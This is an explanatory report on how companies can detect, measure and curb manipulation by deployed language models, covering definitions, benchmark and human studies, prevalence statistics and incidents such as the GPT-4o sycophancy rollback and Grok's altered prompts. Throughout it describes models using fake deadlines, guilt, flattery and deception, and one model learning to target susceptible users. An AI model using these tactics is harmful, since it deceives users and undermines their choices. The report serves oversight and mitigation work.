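# What a company can do when its deployed AI model manipulates users: warnings, monitoring, output filters and changes to the model

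## What counts as manipulation by a deployed model, and where a company can intervene

Companies now use large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, as tutors, shop assistants, companions and advisers. These models can steer users by flattering them, making them feel guilty, presenting facts selectively or pursuing an aim users haven't been told about. The company running the model may discover this only after release. It can then change the model or its instructions, monitor conversations for signs of the behaviour, block bad replies before anyone sees them, or tell users what has been happening. The right remedy depends on what the model is doing, what causes the behaviour, and where between the model and the user the company can intervene.

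Suppose an advice chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations a day and manipulates the user in about 0.5% of them, or 5,000. That share is the prevalence of manipulation. The chatbot answers questions about debts, job offers and family quarrels, mostly well. But it presses some users to buy a paid plan by claiming that an offer ends tonight, when no such offer exists. When a user wants to leave for good, it says it thought they were serious about sorting their life out.

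### Manipulation and its relatives

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or choices, including by open argument and evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that works by concealment or by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses, rather than by reasons the person can assess. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) also treats manipulation, roughly, as a kind of persuasion, though some philosophers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", meaning honest argument that leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse.

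Deception is narrower than manipulation, since it works by planting a false belief. The chatbot's imaginary offer is deception, but its guilt line may not be, because a user can feel guilty without believing anything false. Manipulation can even consist of true statements that a fact-checker would pass. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells you about recent, real crashes to keep you off a plane.

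Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It only partly overlaps with manipulation. A model that accepts a user's wrong sum is sycophantic but may not be steering the user toward anything. If a model praises a user's judgement just before recommending the paid plan, it is using flattery as a manipulative tactic.

These lines are harder to draw in a transcript than in theory. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. The chatbot's replies could easily mix a good reason to buy the paid plan with a fake deadline.

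### Four features, and the trouble with intent

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It may still not act on the incentive, for instance because training never happened upon the behaviour.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective.
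- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** One proposal they review counts an action as harmful if the person would, on balance, have been better off without it.

Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a model. On one formal account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to do at least as well as any alternative. To check the last condition, an investigator needs the agent's utility function and its model of the world, but a language model has no readable copy of either. Researchers also disagree on how much planning intent requires.

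Dropping intent also has a drawback, because a model that produces a guilt-inducing line once, by chance, would then count as a manipulator. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) accepts this drawback and defines manipulation without intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) keeps intent but imputes it based on the designer's aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) seems to offer the most usable alternative for a company handling an incident. On its "indifference" account, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. A company can apply this test by asking what function a message serves, without settling what the model "meant". The chatbot's guilt line serves to keep the user from leaving but gives her no reason to stay that she could weigh. Human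 intent still matters for deciding where to intervene. If an employee wrote the instruction to use guilt, the company can start with that instruction.

These authors also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if they don't. Klenk's counterexamples are a seller baking cookies for house buyers who know why, and subscriptions that are tedious to cancel. Both influence people who see what is going on. The chatbot's guilt line looks like a similar case, since a user may recognise the move and stay anyway. A definition that required concealment would therefore miss half of what this chatbot does.

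### How a good conclusion can come from manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which comes from the result of influence, from process harm, which comes from how the influence works. Honest argument can cause outcome harm, as when good advice about diet leads someone to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation causes process harm whatever its result, because it undermines the person's capacity to decide for themselves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that manipulation causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

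Suppose a user talks to the chatbot every day and would save money on the paid plan. The chatbot falsely tells her that the offer ends tonight, and she buys the plan and is pleased with it. She was right that the plan was worth buying, but only by luck, because the fake deadline would have persuaded her just as well if the plan had been useless to her.

The distinction also matters to the company in practice, because the process leaves traces in the transcript, while outcomes happen out of the company's sight. Outcomes also differ between people. El-Sayed and colleagues note that calorie tracking may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. But transcripts have limits as evidence. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an innocent remark, so wording alone does not show whether a message is manipulative. And in nine experiments with 10,101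 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it changed beliefs or behaviour. The 5,000 invented conversations a day are therefore a count of attempts, and harm has to be measured separately.

El-Sayed and colleagues group the ways models influence people into six mechanisms and rank them by risk of process harm. They call the ranking inexact and invite others to contest it.

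| Mechanism | Risk of process harm | What it could look like in the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | A deadline that does not exist; a claim to be a qualified financial adviser |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Guilt at leaving; "everyone in your position upgrades" |
| Anthropomorphism (human-like traits) | Intermediate | A claim to miss the user |
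| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Flattery; agreement with whatever the user thinks |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | Only the paid plan's advantages; the dearest plan named first, as an anchor |
| Personalisation | Lower | An argument fitted to fears the user mentioned last week |

Personalisation comes last because tailoring an honest argument to the listener is not harmful in itself. But it makes the other mechanisms stronger. For example, fearmongering works better when the model has a record of the user's anxieties.

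### Where the behaviour comes from

A model's training data usually contains examples of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues consider imitation of such text, including novels, the simplest way for manipulation to arise. Four things can then elicit it in a deployed product.

Manipulation can come from training that rewards approval. After learning from text, most assistants are trained further on people's ratings, which makes highly rated replies more likely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported sycophancy in a range of assistants and traced it partly to these ratings, because people sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. The model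 learned to report that a failed booking had succeeded and to encourage drug use in simulated users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, it picked them out from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

The susceptible users in that experiment were characters the researchers had deliberately made gullible or overdependent, so it shows that such targeting can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Still, even when manipulation is as rare as the chatbot's 0.5%, it could fall mostly on the people least able to resist it.

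Manipulation can also come from an operator's instructions. An operator is a business that builds its own product on another company's model. It steers the model through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Akbulut and colleagues used the system prompt to give a model a covert goal. In one condition the prompt also listed manipulative cues to use; in the other it listed none and told the model not to deceive. They found that the model could manipulate when prompted to do so. An operator may not have to ask for manipulation outright, and an instruction such as "Increase upgrades" might be enough. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority on their own.

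A commercial aim can also influence a model without appearing in any instruction. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions tuning a model to maximise screen time. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts stated intents, such as helping or informing, with hidden ones, such as upselling or retaining the user. A hidden incentive is an aim of this second kind, which the system serves without the user's knowledge. Klenk describes how one can arise through automated A/B tests, which show different versions to different users and adopt the most successful one. The person who started the test wanted sales and may never have looked at how the winning version produced them.

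Lastly, an update can have effects that nobody foresaw. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

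That episode involved both a reward for approval and the unforeseen effects of an update, and real cases will often mix sources like this. When and where the behaviour appears can help identify the source. If the hypothetical chatbot began using guilt on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. If it uses guilt only in one operator's product, the likely cause is that operator's system prompt.

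### The path of one message

Suppose a user tells the chatbot that she wants to cancel. The company can act at five points as her message and the chatbot's reply pass through the system.

1. **System prompt.** The software puts the standing instructions ahead of her words and sends everything to a model. The company can rewrite the instructions, or route the conversation to a different model.
2. **Model.** The model generates a reply that makes her feel guilty. The company can replace this version with an earlier one, a step called rollback, or retrain it. Changes to the model or its configuration that make it manipulate less are ways of curtailing the behaviour.
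3. **Output filter.** A separate component checks the reply before she has read it, and can block, replace or rewrite it.
4. **Screen.** The reply appears, and the company can put something next to it. An identity label says only that she is talking to an AI. A warning says that the system may be influencing her, and an intent disclosure says what it has instructions to make her believe or do. A transparency layer shows which tactics the replies use and whose aims they may serve.
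5. **User.** She reads the reply and decides. The company can still write to her afterwards.

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads conversations and flags suspected manipulation. It does not change the model's replies, so it helps users only if someone acts on its flags.

A company can intervene faster at some points than at others. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst effects of the GPT‑4o problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

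Most of the mitigations that El-Sayed and colleagues survey act before the user sees the reply. Prompts that ask for non-manipulative text are easy to write but fragile. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can learn to spot manipulation from labelled examples; Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built some for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A company could use them to filter replies or to supply the reward when it retrains the model. Human raters are a weaker source of reward, since they may not notice manipulation or may even like it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, would not depend on people judging manipulative text, but it remains difficult in very large models.

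### Changing the reply and changing its reception

Instructions, rollback, retraining and filters change what the user reads. Labels, warnings and transparency layers are meant to change how a reply affects the user without altering the reply itself. For example, the interface that Smith and colleagues built shows the user the tactics and hidden incentives in each reply, while the agent behind it keeps pursuing its hidden objective.

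A filter that removes the guilt line stops the attempt before it reaches the user, while a label leaves her to notice the warning, understand it and work out what to do next. A false claim can at least be corrected, but Smith and colleagues point out that no established response exists for someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulating them. Klenk warns that disclaimers may counter hidden influence but fail against influence that works in other ways. Exposure should therefore help more against the chatbot's concealed sales aim than against its use of guilt, which can make the user feel bad even when she knows it is a tactic. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that relying on exposure shifts the work of resisting manipulation from the perpetrator to the victim.

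This is a reason to fix the reply where the company can. But users can't see when such a fix fails, because a manipulative reply that gets past the filter looks like ordinary advice. Retraining can also go wrong. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the result was sometimes subtler manipulation. On-screen measures, such as warnings, don't require access to the model's training, so an operator who rents the model can use them too, and they can start before anyone has found the source of the behaviour.

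## Confirming that the model manipulates, and how often

A single complaint can start an inquiry. Suppose a user reports that an advice chatbot told her an offer ended at midnight, but the offer was still there the next morning. A transcript circulating online or a bad result in an internal test could raise the same suspicion. At this point the company knows only that one reply looks wrong, not what caused it or how often users get replies like it.

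### From a complaint to a cause

Before trying a fix, the company should save the conversation along with the model version, the full system prompt, anything the product's memory supplied about the user, any documents the software passed to the model, the sampling settings, and the user's group in any A/B test running at the time. An engineer who edits the system prompt first may lose the only configuration in which the behaviour occurs. The company should also check whether the model's claim was false. If the model said an offer ended at midnight, and the marketing team had planned to end it then but later extended it, the deadline was accurate when the user read it.

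The next step is to reproduce the behaviour. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a guilt trip one time and a polite goodbye the next. An engineer replays the saved conversation up to the user's last message, generates many new replies and counts how many contain the tactic. It takes many replies because a small sample can easily miss the tactic. If it appears in 5% of replies, twenty replays will miss it about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The replays should also run at the live product's temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature of zero the model nearly always gives the same reply, so a tactic that appears in 5% of live replies may never appear in the replays.

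Once the behaviour recurs at a measurable rate, the engineer can look for its cause by changing one thing and keeping everything else fixed.

| What changes | Comparison | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's instructions against neutral ones | The instructions elicit the behaviour |
| Model version | The current model against the previous one | An update introduced it |
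| Memory | With and without stored details about the user | The model tailors the tactic to the person |
| User's stated view | The user is in favour, against, or gives no view | The model is agreeing with whatever the user thinks |

Suppose the guilt line appears in 40 of 200 replays of the saved configuration, in 4 of 200 with a neutral system prompt, and in 6 of 200 with the old model and the operator's prompt (invented figures). The behaviour then mostly needs both the new model and the operator's instructions, so changing either would remove most of it, and the company can choose whichever is faster to change. This method fails when two causes can each produce the behaviour alone, because removing one leaves the other and neither seems to matter. If no single change lowers the rate, it makes more sense to strip the configuration down to the bare model and add the parts back.

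A company can start by checking the system prompt, because the rate of manipulation can depend heavily on it. With the two prompts that Akbulut and colleagues compared, 30.3% of replies in conversations about public policy contained at least one manipulative tactic when the prompt listed tactics to use, and 8.8% did when it gave only a covert goal. Model versions can also differ a lot. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had worsened and complied with almost any request. The study tested compliance with requests to persuade, which is different from manipulating a user unasked, but its result is a reason not to assume that a newer version behaves better.

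Engineers can also have a second language model play the user, which is inexpensive and exposes nobody to harm. With simulated participants, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when the prompt listed the tactics and 22.3% when it gave only the covert goal, both more than double the figures for real people. Simulated users are therefore useful for comparing configurations, but not for estimating how often customers encounter manipulation.

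### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model attempts manipulation, and efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. Replays measure only propensity. Measuring efficacy requires studying people.

Google DeepMind measured whether Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people, and how often, in nine studies announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). The studies covered three domains in each of three countries: the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants first gave a view on a scale of 0 to 100: their support for a policy, their split of an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or their preference between two fictitious food supplements. A third then read static cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one side with or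 without a list of tactics in its prompt. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint toward the favoured side, and as strengthened if it moved at least half the distance from its starting point to the extreme. They report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after a chat by the odds after the cards, so 1 means no difference. In each cell below, the first figure is for prompts that listed tactics and the second is for prompts that gave only the covert goal. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes 1.

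| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle (petition, expert advice) | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, among participants who initially disagreed with the model's choice of fund, 65% switched to it when the model's prompt listed tactics, compared with 35% of those who read cards instead. In health, the model did little better than the cards, and when given only a covert goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

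These figures don't isolate the effect of manipulation. The cards were one-sided too, so the study compared a biased conversation with a biased page of text. It also counted a participant swayed by a good explanation of the funds the same as one swayed by fear. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and they suggest that the back-and-forth may have helped people engage with the technical details. The public policy results are consistent with this, since listing tactics more than tripled the share of replies that used them but didn't significantly change any outcome.

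According to King, success in one domain does not predict success in another. That seems right as a practical warning, but the reasons are unclear because the tasks and the cards both differed across the three domains. The health cards were written as focus-group reviews and moved people more than the other cards did, which left the model less room to beat them. Results also varied by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showing a significant difference. A reassuring result on supplements in the UK is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that gives debt advice in India.

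In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the user's sources correlated with more. This doesn't show that the chatbot's appeal to guilt is harmless, because a model may resort to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The correlations also weren't corrected for the number of tests.

To test whether its own chatbot's tactics work, a company needs a different comparison group. It could recruit consenting participants, give half the saved configuration and the other half the same chatbot without the fake deadline, and compare how many in each group choose the paid plan. DeepMind has released its study materials, which would save some of the work. But King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

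### What a benchmark score means for a live product

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, and running one is much cheaper than a study with people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts written to elicit six "dark patterns", a term from web design for interfaces that steer users against their interests. These are favouring the developer's own products, fostering a false friendship to retain the user, sycophancy, claiming human traits, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it). Three language models judged the replies of 14 models and flagged dark patterns in 48% of the replies on average, from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking.

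Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke manipulation, and call the result "expected" for that reason, so it does not mean that half of ordinary conversations contain manipulation. They also tested models without the system prompts that shape real products. Their six categories leave out some patterns, including "confirmshaming", or making people feel bad about declining, which they say subscription products may show. The invented chatbot's guilt line is an example of confirmshaming.

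Newer results are lower but no easier to turn into a rate for a product. In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 40 models, none of them from 2026, on 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English that covered ten categories of dark pattern. On average, 28.2% of replies in Chinese and 28.9% in English contained a dark pattern. Claude Opus 4 in its reasoning mode had the lowest rates, at 17.9% in Chinese and 11.7% in English. Liu and colleagues left out prompts that a model refused for safety reasons, so those refusals don't count as replies free of dark patterns.

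A few models appear in both benchmarks, and their scores differ widely. GPT-4o showed dark patterns in 55% of replies on *DarkBench* and in about 20% on the English half of *DarkBench+*. For user retention, a category in both, its rates were 84% and 36%. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, but Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, also fell from 61% to 30%. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts and the judges, so neither benchmark's scores can be used as an estimate of how often a product manipulates its users.

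A company can run the same benchmark prompts through its current and previous configurations, including their system prompts, and investigate if the measured rate of manipulation jumps. It should do this in every language it serves. For one large Qwen model, Liu and colleagues found user-retention patterns in 87% of replies in Chinese and 96% in English.

### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

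To find out how many conversations contain manipulation, the company has to draw some at random and read them. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations from one day and find manipulation in 10 (again invented figures). The estimate is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. Another random sample might have contained 7 or 14, so the estimate needs an interval. The Wilson interval suits rare events:

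(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.005), n is the sample size (2,000), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.27% to 0.92%, or roughly 2,700 to 9,200 conversations a day. The textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), is less accurate and would give 0.19% to 0.81%. If reviewers find no cases, that formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval for 0 in 2,000 reaches 0.19%, so a sample with no cases would still be compatible with as many as about 1,900 manipulative conversations a day. Quadrupling the sample to 8,000 conversations, with 40 cases found, would narrow the range only to between 0.37% and 0.68%.

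The interval accounts for sampling error but assumes that the reviewers are right. When manipulation is rare, even a few reviewer errors can badly distort the estimate. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a test chatbot that gave manipulative replies at fixed points in a conversation. Two of the researchers then coded 150 of its replies without seeing the script. They did well, but each marked 2 of the 99 neutral replies as manipulative. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of the 1,990 harmless conversations in the company's sample, they would add about 40 false cases to the 10 real ones and report a prevalence of 2.5% instead of 0.5%. A second reviewer should therefore read every conversation that the first one marks, and someone should also reread some of the unmarked ones to check for missed cases.

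Some cases will remain borderline. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count manipulation tactics, and it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. The human labels were not a reliable standard either, since expert and lay judgements on a small sample of these hard cases agreed no better than chance. The written definition of manipulation that reviewers use can change the estimate by more than the sampling error does, so the company has to keep the definition fixed if it wants to compare one month with the next. Automatic detection also makes errors, which matter most when a program has to read all million conversations.

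The measured rate also depends on whether replies or conversations are counted. DeepMind's 8.8% is a share of replies, while the chatbot's 0.5% is a share of conversations. If each reply had a 1% chance of containing a manipulative tactic, independent of the others, almost 10% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one.

An average also doesn't show how manipulation is distributed among users. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, an overall rate of 0.5% could mean that 2% of users encounter manipulation in a quarter of their conversations and the rest encounter none. This pattern is worth checking for because Williams and colleagues showed that models can learn to single out susceptible users. The company can sample extra conversations from groups it worries about, such as users who mention debt or loneliness, and give those conversations less weight when it calculates the overall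 rate.

### Why complaints cannot replace the sample

Complaints are free and don't require anyone to read 2,000 conversations. But users can only complain about manipulation they notice, and they miss a lot of it. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, for 11 kinds of dark pattern, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11. Thirty-one of the 34 spotted an assistant pushing particular brands, but only 17 spotted excessive flattery. One participant called it "heart-warming" when a reply praised a user for stopping medication.

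Those conditions made manipulation easier to notice. The participants had a neutral reply to compare with and an interviewer asking about manipulation, and most were students in their twenties who often used chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues staged live conversations in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation, with a button for flagging suspicious replies. Eighty per cent of them flagged none of the manipulative replies. Complaining takes more effort than pressing a button, so users presumably complain about an even smaller share of manipulation.

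The complaints a company does receive are a skewed sample, because users report some kinds of manipulation more often than others. Participants in the same experiment flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot claimed human experiences and 4% of the sycophantic ones, although they went along with the chatbot's suggestion about three-quarters of the time in both cases. If the two tactics were equally common, complaints at these rates would make claims of human experience look three and a half times as common as sycophancy. Changes in the number of complaints can also mislead, since complaints may double because manipulation has doubled or because users have learned from a newspaper what to look for.

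Complaints can still reveal behaviour that is likely too rare to show up in the sample. Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day and encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine in 1 of every 100,000. That is ten people a day, yet a random sample of 2,000 conversations has only a 2% chance of including one of these cases. The company should use complaints to learn what kinds of manipulation occur, search its logs for similar cases, and use the sample to estimate how common manipulation is.

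### Deciding how fast to act

A company should respond faster to those ten conversations about medicine than to 5,000 fake deadlines. A severity ranking should therefore be based first on the worst plausible harm to a user, and then on prevalence. The levels and times below are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own before an incident, when nobody is yet arguing for a particular answer.

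| Level | Worst plausible result | Example in the invented chatbot | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death or serious injury | Praise for stopping prescribed medicine | Contain within hours, on one verified transcript |
| High | A loss the user cannot easily undo | Fear used to push someone in debt into a loan or out of a job | Contain within a day, once replays reproduce it |
| Moderate | A limited loss that a refund can repair | A fake deadline that sells a paid plan | Fix within days, with a prevalence estimate in hand |
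| Low | Wasted time or irritation | Empty praise before an otherwise sound answer | Fix in the next planned update |

A case should move up a level if there is evidence that the manipulation mainly affects people who are less able to resist it, such as children or users in distress, or if it happens on a large scale. If one in twenty of the 5,000 manipulative conversations a day sold a $20 plan, the chatbot would be taking $5,000 a day from people under false pretences, and the total loss would not be minor even though each person's was. For this decision the company should use the upper end of the interval, 9,200 conversations, because an underestimate would harm users. It should give less weight to the efficacy figures, because a tactic that fails on the average study participant can still work on the person who is most afraid.

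At the critical level, the company responds first and then works carefully through the replays, comparisons and samples. For example, routing conversations about medication to a different model for a weekend does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, and the investigation can continue during the switch, provided someone saved the original configuration beforehand.

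## Curtailing the behaviour: rollback, new instructions, rerouting and retraining

Once a company knows which configuration produces the manipulation, it can start changing that configuration. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures for a model found to be dangerous after release: limits on who may use it, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and finally shutdown. The paper was written with catastrophes such as new pandemics in mind, and some of its measures would do little here. Halving the number of messages a user can send, for example, would not change the share of replies that are manipulative. But the paper's advice on preparation still applies. A company should decide in advance who can order each measure, and its contracts with operators should allow it to change or withdraw a model at short notice.

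The times below are rough estimates. Withdrawal comes late in the order, even though switching a model off takes minutes, because people who depend on the model need notice.

| Measure | What it changes | Time | What it can break | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The standing instructions | Hours | Tone, unrelated tasks | Another tactic replaces the one the company banned |
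| Roll back | The model version | About a day | Every improvement in the newer version | The old version manipulates too |
| Reroute | Which model answers some messages | Hours with a working router, otherwise weeks | Continuity within a conversation | Manipulation persists where the router doesn't switch |
| Restrict a feature or group | Memory, topics, access | Hours to days | Useful features, including for people at no risk | The tactic appears outside the restricted group |
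| Withdraw | Access to the model | Minutes, or weeks with notice | Work and attachments that depend on it | Users rebuild the model elsewhere |
| Retrain | The model itself | Weeks or months | Potentially any behaviour | Test scores improve, but independent readers still find manipulation |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a company using the first two measures. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It had tested the model beforehand, and most of the results looked good.

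Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts showed no problems. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought it "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

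The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the model, partly through the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used as a reward in the update's training. A model that has learned to flatter people tends to do well on such a test.

OpenAI watched the release for two days, then edited the system prompt before beginning the rollback. The edit was a quick stopgap during the rollback, which the company carried out gradually to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The rollback also removed the update's other changes, which included attempts to improve the model's use of memory and fresher data.

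OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities. The second, published on 2 May, detailed the training and the missed warnings. It added that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither explanation reports how often the model gave sycophantic replies before and after each fix, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt edit achieved on its own.

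The rollback also did not rid GPT-4o of sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in the model for some time before April. Months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in both sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance. A rollback restores the previous version's level of manipulation, so a company should measure that level before treating the incident as over.

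OpenAI also changed how it releases models. It said that problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The pre-launch checks had missed the fault, so this case supports monitoring more than it supports the new launch process.

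### Changing the instructions, and controlling who changes them

An edited system prompt takes effect with the next message, but the model itself stays the same, so a new instruction has to counteract whatever the model learned in training. Adding a ban is therefore weaker than removing the instruction that causes the trouble. For example, the model that Akbulut and colleagues told not to deceive still used manipulative tactics in pursuit of its covert goal. If the invented chatbot's prompt contains "Increase upgrades", the company should delete that line before it tries adding "Never make users feel guilty". With only the ban, the model might stop using guilt but use the fake deadline more often, so the replays after an edit should count every tactic.

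Sometimes nobody approved the faulty instruction. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, including some about business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, which users could not see, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

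OpenAI's faulty update had gone through its normal approval process, so OpenAI changed its tests. At xAI, someone had bypassed the review process, so the company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not name the person responsible or publish the exact change. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025), which suggests that it had not fixed the underlying weakness the first time.

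A worse incident followed in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. This was hate speech rather than manipulation, but it shows how hard it can be to find the faulty line in a prompt. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update on the night of 7 July brought old instructions back into use, and they were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to three instructions. These told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging, which many product teams could have written.

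xAI had already removed a different line on 8 July. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), that line told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. It was the obvious suspect, but it isn't among the lines that xAI later blamed. Deleting the most suspicious sentence may be sensible in the first hour. The company still needs replays to find out whether the behaviour has stopped.

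Publishing the prompts helped outsiders check xAI's explanation. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed never appeared in the history of its published prompts. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish them for their frontier systems.

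Better control over prompts would not have solved every problem with Grok. In March 2026 X was investigating the chatbot again over racist and offensive posts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Settings can also change by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI mistakenly shortened one model's thinking time in a mode meant for longer thought, and took 25 days to restore the setting. Automatically comparing the live configuration with the last approved one would catch both accidental changes like this and changes made by an employee acting alone.

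### Sending some conversations to another model

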